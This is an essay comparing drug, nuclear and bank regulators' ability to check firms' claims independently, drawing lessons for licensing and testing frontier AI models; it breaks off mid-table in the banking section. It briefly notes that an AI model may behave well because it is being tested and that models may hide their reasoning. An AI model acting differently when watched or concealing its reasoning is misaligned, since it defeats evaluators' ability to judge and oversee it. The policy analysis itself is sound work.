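1. The company tests the molecule on animals and applies to test it on people. The FDA has 30 days to stop the trial, which can otherwise begin.
2. Early trials look for toxic effects, usually in healthy volunteers, and later ones test the drug on patients. Before the largest trials, the company and the FDA discuss who will take part, what the comparison group will receive and which result will count as success. The company can ask for the FDA's agreement in writing.
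3. The company submits its application, which includes data on each patient in a standard electronic format as well as its own analysis.
4. The FDA's doctors, pharmacologists and statisticians review the application. The statisticians rerun the main analysis from the patient data and check whether the result survives different assumptions.
5. Inspectors visit the factory and some of the trial sites, where they compare the hospital's files with what the company submitted.
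6. If the decision is difficult, the FDA may consult an advisory committee of outside experts. The committee meets in public, with the agency's analysis and the company's in front of it, and its vote is not binding.
7. The FDA approves the drug for particular uses or sends the company a letter explaining what is wrong. *Certified Safe* gives the time for this review as 6 to 10 months.
8. Once the drug is on sale, the FDA collects reports of side effects. It can require more trials, change the label or take the drug off the market.

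Reanalysis can change the result even if the company has been honest. Suppose 200 patients take a drug and 200 take a placebo. Fifty people leave the drug group because of side effects, and 20 leave the placebo group. Of those who finish, 90 out of 150 improve on the drug (60 per cent) and 90 out of 180 improve on the placebo (50 per cent). If the regulator's statistician counts everyone who left as a failure, the success rate is 90 out of 200 (45 per cent) in both groups. An official who had only the company's summary would see a ten-point advantage for the drug, and might not know to ask about the people who left.

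Erick Turner, a former FDA reviewer, and colleagues showed in 2008 why it matters to have all the data. They compared the FDA's reviews of 74 antidepressant trials with the versions published in medical journals. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials (51 per cent) positive. Companies or researchers had published 37 of those, but only 14 of the other 36, and 11 of those 14 were presented as positive. A doctor who read the journals would have found 51 trials, 48 of them (94 per cent) apparently positive. The FDA knew about the unpublished trials because companies had to register trials with it before starting them.

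Companies still run the trials, and the FDA sees only part of what happens in them. Carpenter and Ezell note in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that a company may have access to trial records that the regulator lacks. The health department's inspector general estimated in 2007 that inspectors had visited only about 1 per cent of trial sites over several years. The FDA's independence therefore rests mostly on fixing the question in advance and then holding the data needed to answer it.

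Companies also have a reason to cooperate. They make most of their money from new drugs, as Carpenter and Ezell point out, and a company that misleads the FDA about one drug will have to bring the next one to the same agency. The FDA usually demands more evidence than companies would want for their own purposes, so they do more testing.

### The European Medicines Agency

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses many new medicines for the EU, has relied more on companies' analyses. Teams from two national agencies study each application and can ask the company for further calculations, but they have not routinely received patient-level data to analyse themselves. The EMA began a pilot project to analyse such data in 2022. A committee of national experts makes a recommendation, and the European Commission takes the formal decision.

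European regulators used to accept summaries of the data and weaker experiments. Carpenter and Ezell report that Europe then moved towards American standards, and that many observers now consider it stricter than the United States. If those observers are right, a regulator can be demanding without redoing the statistics, as long as it can refuse a drug and has staff who can read a trial report.

### Staff, fees and the cuts of 2025 and 2026

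Company fees make up 52 per cent of the FDA's budget for the 2026 financial year ($3.64 billion of about $7.07 billion), according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026). That budget also covers food, tobacco and medical devices. For the human drugs programme alone, companies pay 73 per cent ($1.81 billion of $2.50 billion), up from 65 per cent in 2021.

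Congress introduced fees for prescription drug companies in 1992 because reviews were slow, and the FDA accepted review deadlines in return. The median review fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, according to figures in *Certified Safe*, though fees were not the only cause. A company owes the application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, so the agency loses no money by refusing a single application. But Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the FDA negotiates the terms with the industry first. This gives companies a regular chance to ask for faster or easier reviews.

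Deadlines may have done more harm than the industry fees themselves. In 2008 Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. The FDA disputed some of the data. The EMA gets around 90 per cent of its income from fees, so if it is stricter than the FDA, the share of a regulator's income that comes from industry is a poor guide to how lenient it is.

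In 2025 the Trump administration laid off thousands of FDA employees, and others left or retired early. According to its budget request for 2027, the FDA had the equivalent of 20,306 full-time staff in the 2025 financial year and an estimated 18,057 at the start of the next, a fall of 11 per cent. Staff in the human drugs programme fell by 14 per cent, from 8,057 to 6,929, while the programme's budget rose slightly. Fees had paid for 885 of the 1,128 posts the programme lost, so losing those 885 saved taxpayers no money.

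The administration proposed an 11.5 per cent cut in the taxpayers' contribution for 2026. Mezher (2025), in *FDA proposes FY 2026 budget; Makary offers details on staff attrition*, reports that the agency hoped AI tools and staff consolidation would make up for the cut. Congress cut the contribution by only about 4 per cent. The 2027 request would again reduce public money for the drugs programme and raise the industry's share to 75 per cent. It would also move the National Center for Toxicological Research, one of the FDA's main laboratories, to another agency.

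The agency is now trying to replace staff it lost. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, reports that drug developers are finding it harder to deal with the agency. The FDA has had no permanent head since Marty Makary resigned in spring 2026. Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*, says some analysts expect the vacancy to last for the rest of the president's term. In October, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*, former heads of the agency criticised the mass firings, and some staff feared that a new performance assessment would lead to more firings.

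The law and the companies' duty to submit data are unchanged, so the FDA could recover by hiring. But new reviewers will need years to learn what their predecessors knew. Politics may be a more serious threat than understaffing. Under a pilot programme, the FDA promises a decision within months to some companies that agree to make their drugs more affordable or manufacture them in the United States, neither of which is evidence that a drug works.

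### The FDA and the AI testing bodies

The table compares the FDA's human drugs programme, after the cuts, with the three bodies that test or supervise AI models.

| | FDA, human drugs | AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 6,929 | More than 100 technical | Budget would pay for about 40 | More than 125, many not technical |
| Yearly budget | $2.5 billion | £66 million | $10–15 million | Part of the Commission's |
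| Can compel data | Yes | No | No | Yes, since August 2026 |
| Can block release | Yes | No | No | No advance approval, but can restrict or withdraw a model |
| Agreed measures of success | For many diseases | Few | Few | Few |
| Laboratories | Own laboratories, but companies run the trials | Own test software and access to public computing | Own tests, little money for computing | Relies partly on contractors |

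The drugs programme has about 170 times CAISSI's budget, but it also has far more to do. It approves around 50 new drugs in a typical year and oversees thousands of older ones, their generic copies and the factories that make them. Only a few companies train frontier models, so an AI regulator could do its job well with much less money than the FDA.

AI testers have one advantage over the FDA, which can't repeat a trial on several thousand patients. AISI can run its own experiment on a model within days if it has access.

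Doctors and regulators broadly agree that a cancer drug should help people live longer, and they can measure this by counting deaths. Nobody has a comparable measure of whether an AI model is safe to release, and more money would not quickly produce one. A developer and a regulator could look at the same test results and disagree about whether the model had passed.

### When the FDA had the evidence and still went wrong

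In 1999 the FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck. The next year a trial of about 8,000 patients found 20 heart attacks among those taking Vioxx and 4 among those taking an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. The article on the trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* reported only 17 of the 20 heart attacks, but the FDA had the full number and published it in February 2001.

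The FDA couldn't simply order a company to change a drug's label, so it negotiated with Merck at length before a warning about heart attacks was added to the Vioxx label in April 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, when another of its trials showed a higher risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, a safety scientist at the FDA, and colleagues estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Graham told the Senate that superiors had pressed him to soften his conclusions.

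The FDA knew more about Vioxx than the journal's readers did, but was slow to act on what it knew. Its power was much weaker after approval than before. In 2007, Congress gave it the power to order label changes and safety studies, but follow-up remained inconsistent. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had completed only 26 of 85 promised studies five years later.

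Aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, is a harder case. Biogen stopped two large trials in March 2019 because an early analysis suggested they would fail. With more data, one trial showed a small benefit at the higher dose and the other showed none. The FDA's own statistician concluded that the evidence was inadequate. In November 2020 the advisory committee voted on whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, none yes, and one was uncertain.

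The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 anyway. It said it did so because the drug cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain, which it thought was reasonably likely to help patients. Three members of the committee resigned. A congressional investigation later counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in a year, and criticised them for working so closely on the document they gave the committee. The EMA's experts recommended against approval in December 2021.

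The FDA had the expertise to judge the evidence, since it held the patient data and its own statistician had analysed them. Senior officials preferred a more favourable reading, which Biogen shared, perhaps because they were too close to the company or because they wanted to offer something to patients with few options. But the FDA had published its statistician's objections, so outsiders could use them. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, largely refused to pay for the drug outside trials, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024.

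Reviewers' careers are another reason for doubt. In the *BMJ* in 2016, Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad traced 55 people who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs for the FDA between 2001 and 2010. Of the 26 who had left the agency, 15 later worked or consulted for the drug industry. The prospect of such a job could make a reviewer lenient, but Bien and Prasad studied one small group and did not test whether those who left had approved more drugs. Companies may also hire former reviewers for their knowledge of what the FDA will ask for.

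AISI's senior scientists moved in the other direction, from developers into government. Both agencies have close ties to industry, but FDA reviewers usually learn drug review at the FDA. The agency teaches them its own way of judging evidence, and companies then pay to understand that method.

### Could approval work for AI models?

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a company must test its product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. They argue that this works for medicines partly because of conditions that AI doesn't yet meet.

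A drug is a fixed molecule, so the experience of thousands of patients helps predict how it will affect the next one. Developers and their customers keep modifying AI models, and it isn't clear how large a change should require a new approval. Researchers have known for decades that drugs can damage the liver, and they can measure the risk, but nobody has a full list of the harms AI could cause, let alone their probabilities. Unlike a drug, a model may even behave well because it is being tested.

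A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused and harms nobody, but an AI model can cause harm before its release if someone steals it. The developer can also profit from an unreleased model, for example by using it to speed up research. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) observes that drug companies have a strong motive to obey the law because they can't enter the market without approval, while technology companies can treat fines as a routine expense. This is one of the best arguments for approval, but it is weaker for AI because a developer that gets much of a model's value from internal use would have less to lose from a refusal.

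Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval regulation of AI may not exist yet, but they don't rule out such regulation. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and regulators had no veto at first. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that AI regulators could learn what they need to know from lighter rules, such as duties to report tests and accidents. They acknowledge that a catastrophe might come before the regulators had learned enough.

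*Certified Safe* accepts many of these difficulties but is more optimistic. It borrows mainly from aircraft certification. A developer would need permission before training any model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP of compute, and again before releasing it. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on a list of safety requirements and a test for each, much as a drug company and the FDA agree on a trial.

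The proposal also ranks the obstacles by difficulty. It treats the number of firms to supervise as a minor concern, because few can afford to train such models. It treats the lack of precise probabilities as more serious, though a regulator might manage without them. The two it describes as deep problems are writing a complete list of requirements and catching a developer that secretly uses an unapproved model internally.

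Its list of deep problems also includes the compute threshold, and this has proved to be a real weakness, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 would have escaped review. A regulator could lower the threshold, but would then have to review many more models, most of them harmless.

The US executive order of June 2026 left testing voluntary and does not require government approval for a model's release (WilmerHale, *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before a model goes to trusted partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause saying that the order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

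But that summer the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic said it could comply only by shutting them down for everyone, and Fable was unavailable for weeks. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes FDA-style approval of AI, called the result a disguised licensing system that was in some ways worse than a formal one. The government published no standard for what made the models dangerous and no report of an expert evaluation. When the FDA turns down a drug, it sends the company a letter explaining what is wrong with its evidence, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate with the White House in private.

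## Nuclear power: a technology that began inside the state

Drug companies invented most of the medicines that the FDA reviews, so the agency has always studied other people's products. The US government, by contrast, owned the first nuclear reactors, paid nearly everyone who understood them, and barred companies from using the technology commercially until 1954.

### Reactors before there was an industry

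In February 1943 the chemical company DuPont began building a reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, for the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to make an atomic bomb. The reactor started up that November. *History of the Engineering Technology Division* (Greenstreet, 1992) lists four purposes for the site: to make small amounts of plutonium, to work out how to purify it, to study the health hazards, and to train people for the much larger plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington. The University of Chicago's laboratory ran the site, and DuPont's staff learned there before moving to Hanford.

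Company employees therefore had hands-on experience from the start, but the government owned the reactors and kept the results secret. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then gave a near-monopoly to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC).

The type of reactor that most nuclear power stations now use came from the navy. Hyman Rickover ran a joint programme of the navy and the AEC, for which Westinghouse built the reactor of the submarine Nautilus. The submarine first sailed under nuclear power in January 1955. Rickover's group then oversaw the reactor at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, the first full-scale nuclear power station in the United States, which opened in December 1957. The AEC owned the reactor and a local utility ran it. Westinghouse and General Electric, which had both run laboratories for the AEC, became the leading American sellers of reactors. The state never knew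 much more about reactors than these two contractors did, because they had learned the subject at public expense.

Congress opened nuclear power to private firms with a new Atomic Energy Act in 1954. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes this mostly to the Cold War. Officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would build civilian reactors first, and saw no urgent need for the electricity. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) offered to do research for companies in its laboratories, subsidise their own research, and lend them fuel free of charge for seven years. By August 1955 only five utilities or groups of utilities had announced plans to build reactors, and even that pleased and surprised the AEC. Since its officials had to coax companies into the industry, they had little reason to think that the companies knew more than they did.

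### One agency to promote and regulate

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for making weapons, promoting nuclear power and protecting the public from it. Willard Libby, one of its commissioners, feared in 1955 that "this great benefit to mankind will be killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a reactor on Lake Erie, an experimental "fast breeder" that makes more fuel than it uses. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, had reservations about its safety. But the government badly wanted the reactor, and the AEC gave permission anyway. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant and some of the fuel melted, although the plant contained the damage.

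In the late 1960s utilities ordered reactors faster than the AEC could review them. Between 1965 and 1970 its regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent and their caseload by about 600 per cent, so each person had nearly five times as much work. The new reactors were also much larger than the units operators had experience with, which were about 200 megawatts or less. The AEC permitted 28 units of 800 to 1,100 megawatts before the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey had started up. Engineers called this "design by extrapolation", and AI developers do something similar when they predict a large model's behaviour from small ones.

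As reactors grew larger, the main hazard changed. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, because the waste in it is radioactive. An hour after shutdown, a reactor that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat still makes roughly 1 per cent of that, or 30 megawatts, which could boil away about 13 kilograms of water a second. If a pipe broke and nothing replaced the water, the core would melt. Experts trusted the concrete building around a small reactor to hold in the radioactivity even if the core melted. But the makers had not enlarged these buildings in proportion to the reactors, and in 1967 an AEC task force concluded that a molten core might break through. Public safety now depended on the emergency core cooling system, which pumps in water after a leak.

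### The core cooling hearings of 1972 and 1973

Nobody had tested such a system at anything near full size. The AEC had planned since the early 1960s to do so in a purpose-built reactor in Idaho, the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), but it moved money from LOFT to breeder reactor development, and LOFT fell years behind schedule.

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests, called Semiscale, with an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They let the cooling water escape and then injected the emergency supply. Steam pressure held the emergency water back, and about 90 per cent of it ran out through the break without reaching the core. The apparatus differed from a real reactor in shape as well as size, so the result was weak evidence that real systems would fail. It was better evidence against the methods of calculation,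 which had not predicted the result.

The AEC tried to keep the results quiet, withholding them even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. In June 1971 it published interim rules for emergency cooling, and its director of regulation said he was confident that systems meeting them would work. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded two years earlier to oppose the misuse of technology, called the rules vague and meaningless. Some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories expressed similar doubts in milder language. The AEC decided to hold public hearings to settle the matter for all reactors at once.

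The hearings took 135 days between January 1972 and July 1973 and filled more than 22,000 pages. The AEC's regulatory staff and the reactor makers defended the interim rules. The critics had no reactor or laboratory, but they could question witnesses and ask for documents, and they used both to draw out the laboratory scientists' views. Fuel specialists from Oak Ridge testified that overheated fuel rods might swell and block the channels for the emergency water. Specialists from Idaho doubted that the computer programs of the time could predict where the water would go. Alvin Weinberg, Oak Ridge's director, wrote to the AEC's chairman that he distrusted elaborate calculations that nobody had checked with full-scale experiments.

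The AEC's final rule, issued in December 1973, lowered the highest permitted temperature of the metal tubes that hold the fuel from 1,260°C to 1,204°C, because hotter tubes react quickly with steam and become brittle. Walker and Wellock describe the changes to the interim rules as small but important. Later tests in LOFT suggested that emergency cooling worked somewhat better than the cautious calculations had predicted, so the AEC's conclusion was probably right. But the AEC had been far more confident than its evidence justified, and the people who could show this were paid with public money.

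That position had its own risks. Weinberg lost his post at the end of 1973 and later blamed his outspokenness about safety. Dissenting state scientists were not always right, either. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, of the AEC-funded laboratory at Livermore, California, estimated that exposing everyone in the country to the permitted level of radiation would cause 17,000 extra cancers a year. Most radiation specialists thought the two men had greatly exaggerated the danger from nuclear plants. The AEC still proposed cutting the permitted releases by about 99%, partly to reassure the public.

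### A regulator with its own research office

By 1974 the AEC's critics were comparing it to a fox guarding a henhouse, but their complaint was only one reason for breaking it up. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, President Nixon asked Congress for a separate agency, partly because he hoped it would license reactors faster. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act, which broke up the AEC, on 11 October 1974 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened in January 1975. The AEC's laboratories went to a new energy agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

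Congress had made the regulator independent but left the experimental reactors with the agency that promoted nuclear power. To make up for this, it created an Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research inside the NRC. *42 USC 5845* lets the office do research or pay others to do it, and requires other federal agencies to provide research services when the NRC asks and pays for them. The NRC could therefore hire the people who had contradicted its predecessor. CAISI can also ask the Energy Department's laboratories for help, but it can't make developers give those laboratories models to test.

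### Checking an applicant's calculations

A company that wants to build a reactor has to submit a safety case, which includes its own calculation of what would happen in a long list of accidents. *Light Water Reactor Safety Research in the United States*, written in about 1977 by three NRC officials, Bennett, Tong and Murley, describes how the agency meant to make an "independent confirmatory assessment" of such calculations. With today's computer programs in place of the earlier ones, the process runs roughly as follows.

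1. Contractors test one physical process at a time. For example, Battelle's laboratory in Ohio passed steam and water through a one-fifteenth-scale model of a reactor vessel to measure how much of the water reached the bottom.
2. A national laboratory tests a whole cooling system, so that pumps, pipes and core affect one another as they would in an accident.
3. Programmers write a code (the field's word for a simulation program). It divides the plant into many small volumes and calculates, instant by instant, how much water, steam and heat passes from each to the next. RELAP5, from Idaho, and TRACE, the NRC's successor to several older codes, do this for the cooling system. MELCOR, from Sandia National Laboratories, follows an accident after the core starts to melt.
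4. The programmers predict the result of a test and then compare the prediction with the measurement.
5. The applicant submits its safety case, usually calculated with its own code. NRC reviewers check the code's assumptions and the experiments behind it.
6. For the accidents that worry them most, the reviewers or a laboratory build their own model of the plant from the applicant's design data and run it in an NRC code.

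Suppose the applicant calculates that the fuel tubes would reach 1,050°C and the NRC gets 1,190°C. Both results are below the limit of 1,204°C, but the NRC's leaves a margin of 14 degrees instead of 154. The reviewers would ask which assumption accounts for the difference, and could hold back the licence or limit the reactor's power until they had an answer.

The second step depends on scale, which was the greatest weakness of the first Semiscale tests. The table compares the later Semiscale apparatus and LOFT with a large power station. The first two columns use figures from Bennett and colleagues, and the last uses typical values.

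| | Semiscale | LOFT | Large power station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume of cooling system | 1/1,500 | About 1/30 | 1 |
| Heat source | 40 electric rods | 1,300 nuclear fuel rods | About 50,000 nuclear fuel rods |
| Length of core | 1.7 m | 1.7 m | 3.7 m |
| Heat output | 1.6 MW | 55 MW | About 3,400 MW |

In one Semiscale test, the RELAP4 code predicted that the hottest rods would reach 980°C, and they reached 970°C. It was less accurate for the cooler rods, which it predicted would peak at 810°C but which peaked at between 650°C and 900°C. Another code, for the stage when water refloods the core, sometimes predicted peak temperatures well below the measured ones. Such errors make a reactor look safer than it is, and the NRC could correct them only because it had the measurements.

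The checks depended partly on industry. Some of the reflooding tests took place in Westinghouse's facility, and General Electric shared the cost of others. The NRC also relied on applicants for the details of each plant. But it could get a second answer to the central safety question, and no AI regulator can yet do the same for a developer's claim about how its next model will behave.

A regulator's checks can also be thorough but focused on the wrong kind of accident. The AEC and the NRC had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the leak and cut the emergency cooling to a trickle, and about half the core melted. Similar valve failures had happened at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together. The NRC then paid for research on small leaks, began to study operators'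 behaviour and set up an office to review reports from working plants.

The NRC has also used its own evidence to relax its rules. In 1988, after more than a decade of tests, it let companies replace some deliberately pessimistic assumptions in cooling calculations with realistic ones, as long as they calculated the uncertainty.

### Technical support in France and Germany

France, too, developed reactors inside the state, through an atomic energy commission founded in 1945. The commission's safety specialists later became part of a separate public institute, IRSN, which had about 1,700 staff, ran its own experiments and had a computer code for simulating severe accidents. From 2002 until the end of 2024, IRSN assessed the safety cases of the state-owned utility EDF, while a much smaller authority, ASN, made the decisions. IRSN published most of its opinions, so outsiders could see when ASN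 departed from them. A 2024 law merged the two bodies from January 2025, which the government expected to speed up decisions. Many of IRSN's staff objected that experts would find it harder to give unwelcome advice inside the organisation that had to act on it.

Germany gave the same work to GRS, a non-profit company founded in 1977 and owned mainly by the federal government and the country's technical inspection associations. GRS writes its own codes and advises the federal environment ministry, while the inspection associations check individual plants for the state governments that license them. The United States, France and Germany differ in who employs the experts, but in all three the regulator can get a second calculation from people who don't work for the operator. Since Germany closed its last power reactors in April 2023, GRS has had to keep up its skills by studying other countries'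 plants.

### How a state can lose what it knew

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that a country can lose the ability to make an atomic bomb even if it keeps every document. The physics is public, but designing a bomb also depends on tacit knowledge, as training a large AI model does. Physicists underestimated this at first. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent, in an article about their study, that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos because the work would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand people.

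MacKenzie and Spinardi also compared later bomb programmes with the first. Los Alamos opened in 1943 and tested a bomb in a little over two years. The Soviet Union took about four years from the end of the war, even though its spies had obtained a description of the American design. Britain took more than five from its decision to build a bomb, although some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. If written knowledge were enough, the later programmes should have been quicker. Shortages of plutonium and the damage of the war explain some of the delay, so the comparison can't show how much a lack of skill contributed.

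MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews with American nuclear weapons designers bear more directly on regulation. The designers used elaborate computer codes, but they had learned from explosive tests when to trust the output. The United States held its last such test in 1992, and MacKenzie and Spinardi expected this judgement to fade as the designers retired. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, the political scientist Nick Ritchie (2023) treats the same loss as something a disarming country might aim for.

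The United States later lost the ability to make a secret warhead material, codenamed Fogbank. It had last made the material in the 1980s, and when it needed more in the 2000s, it had kept few records and almost all of the people who had made it had left. When engineers finally repeated the process, the material didn't work properly. They eventually found that an impurity in the old ingredients, which modern cleaning removed, had been essential. Such losses need not be permanent, but recovering this skill took years and tens of millions of dollars.

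Reactor regulators face a milder form of this problem. LOFT ran its last test in 1985, and most of the people who worked on it have presumably retired. The codes still incorporate their measurements, but young reviewers have fewer chances than they had to see a code proved wrong.

### New designs and a smaller regulator

The NRC knows most about reactors cooled by ordinary water, because the government built and tested so many. When Westinghouse proposed the AP600, a new water-cooled design, in the 1990s, the NRC paid for its own tests at facilities in Japan and Oregon. Many of today's applicants want to cool their reactors with molten salt, gas or liquid sodium instead. The laboratories ran a few such reactors decades ago, and their records help, but for a new fuel or component the NRC often has to rely on the developer's experiments.

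The NRC has also had to find new codes for these designs. It borrows several from the Energy Department, which created them partly to help developers. Kairos Power, which is building a reactor cooled by molten salt, adapted two codes from the same family for its own safety analysis. If the NRC and a developer start from the same equations, the NRC's calculation can catch a mistake in the developer's inputs but may repeat a mistake in the physics.

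The NRC's capacity has risen and fallen with politics and demand. Congress raised its budget by two-thirds in the early 2000s to prepare for a wave of applications, according to EIRP (2026), a think tank that works on energy policy. The wave didn't come, and the agency shrank again. Applications are now rising while staff leave. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, an audit for Congress published in September 2026, found that the NRC had just under 3,000 staff in July 2024 and had lost a net total of about 500 by June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. Congress had given it new powers to hire directly and pay more, but in two years it had used neither and had only paid bonuses totalling $335,000 to 18 people. GAO also reports that competition from industry makes it harder to keep staff.

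The NRC's independence has also weakened. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on new reactors within 18 months, rewrite its rules and cut staff, though it could add staff for licensing. The order also required a faster route for designs that the Energy or Defense Department had already tested, which gives more weight to the judgement of agencies that want the reactors built. The next month Trump dismissed one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the rules the NRC has since proposed as a step towards encouraging new nuclear power, a duty Congress took from the regulator in 1974.

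The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, disputes that the agency has lost its autonomy. *‘Independence does not mean isolation’* (Acharya, 2026) reports his view that regulators must act faster because demand for electricity is growing so quickly. Faster reviews need not be worse, since some of the time goes on paperwork. *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026) describes how the NRC is using AI to shorten reviews while it tests how far such tools can help. It would be more worrying if the NRC met its deadlines by running fewer calculations of its own. A good way to check would be to compare the number it ran for each application before and after 2025.

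Even after losing staff, the NRC has well over 2,000 employees, a legal veto and 50 years of test data. Reactor companies know their own designs better than the NRC does, but it understands the science of water-cooled reactors well enough to decide which tests to ask for.

### The national laboratories and AI

The laboratories that grew out of the Manhattan Project now help to test AI models. In November 2024 the US government set up a task force on AI and national security that included ten of them. Their clearest advantage is their knowledge of nuclear weapons. Anthropic has worked since 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's warheads. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) quotes the company as saying that a private firm struggles to judge these risks alone because the information is so sensitive.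 Anthropic defers to the state on whether an answer about bomb design is dangerous or nonsense. Its own engineers may not be able to tell, and the law forbids the NNSA scientists who can from explaining all their reasons.

In August 2025 Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) announced a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and worrying ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) gives the example of distinguishing a scientist asking about reactors from a spy seeking weapons secrets. According to FedScoop, the NNSA supplied a list of signs of risk, Anthropic tested the program on more than 300 artificial prompts, and the NNSA checked the results. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public private partnership* reports that the program was right 96 per cent of the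 time, and the company has since applied it to real conversations.

A test on 300 prompts can't show how well the classifier works in use, because worrying conversations are much rarer there. Suppose 100 in a million are worrying and the classifier catches 96 of them. If it wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand, it raises about 1,000 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in ten is real. Anthropic says that early results from real conversations look good. The NNSA knew more than Anthropic when they designed the test, but Anthropic holds the real conversations, so the NNSA presumably relies on the company to learn how the classifier performs.

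The laboratories have similar advantages wherever a model might reveal something the state has long studied, such as dangerous pathogens. These advantages and their large computers do not give them a head start in understanding how a frontier model comes to hide its reasoning, or in predicting what the next model will be able to do. No government ran frontier models before companies did, so the laboratories have no measurements like LOFT's to compare with a developer's forecast.

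The government has also become a customer of AI developers. In 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) offered companies its laboratories' research and lent them fuel. Anthropic's *Genesis Mission partnership* instead describes plans for a company to help the government. Claude would search 50 years of the Energy Department's research and suggest new ideas to its scientists, with support from Anthropic's engineers.

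## Bank supervision: official models and the banks' own

Bank regulators, like reactor regulators, have to judge how a firm would withstand an accident that hasn't happened yet. The US Federal Reserve (the Fed), a central bank that also supervises the largest American banks, uses its own models to estimate how much each bank would lose in a severe recession. Under the Basel II rules, which took effect in Germany in 2007, regulators instead let large banks use their own models to estimate their risks.

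Either way, the estimate helps determine how much capital a bank must have. Capital is funding from the bank's shareholders, including profits the bank has kept. It absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Shareholders generally prefer less capital because the bank can then earn the same profit with less of their money. A bank therefore saves money when its regulator accepts too low an estimate of its risks.

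### What supervisors can see

The Fed assigns teams of examiners to the largest banks. Some have worked from offices inside the banks, where they could read internal reports and question managers.

Banks with at least $100 billion in assets must also send the Fed detailed data for its stress tests. The Fed extended this requirement by three years in May 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Fed Updates Stress-Test Reporting for Major Banks* (2026). Some of the forms list individual mortgages and business loans, much as a drug company's application includes individual patients' records. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, collects quarterly data on what each firm owes each bank, if the sum is at least €1.5 million.

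The Federal Reserve Board employs more than 400 economists with doctorates. It can build models of loan defaults without hiring from the banks, because universities teach the methods and the work needs good data but doesn't need enormous computing power.

### One stress test, step by step

The Fed first tested the largest banks in this way in 2009, during the financial crisis. The 2026 test covered 32 banks.

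1. The Fed published an imaginary scenario in which US unemployment reached 10 per cent during a severe global recession, with heavy losses in property markets.
2. The banks reported their loans, investments and income.
3. The Fed ran the scenario and the banks' data through models that it had developed or chosen itself, as the Federal Reserve (2026) explains. These projected how many borrowers would default and how much the bank would lose on them.
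4. The Fed set the losses against the bank's projected income over nine quarters and found the lowest point of its capital ratio, which is capital divided by assets weighted for risk.
5. In a normal year, the Fed would then set the bank's "stress capital buffer". This is the projected fall in the capital ratio plus a year of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5 per cent.
6. The bank must have enough capital to cover this buffer on top of a basic requirement of 4.5 per cent. The very largest banks also face a surcharge.

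Suppose a bank has $12 billion of capital and $100 billion of loans, all counted at full weight, so its capital ratio is 12 per cent. It expects to earn $5.5 billion during the recession, before loan losses, and plans to pay $0.5 billion in dividends. The table compares the Fed's projection with a more optimistic one from the bank, leaving out tax.

| | Fed's model | Bank's model |
|---|---|---|
| Card loans of $30bn, losing 80% of each default | 20% default: $4.8bn | 15% default: $3.6bn |
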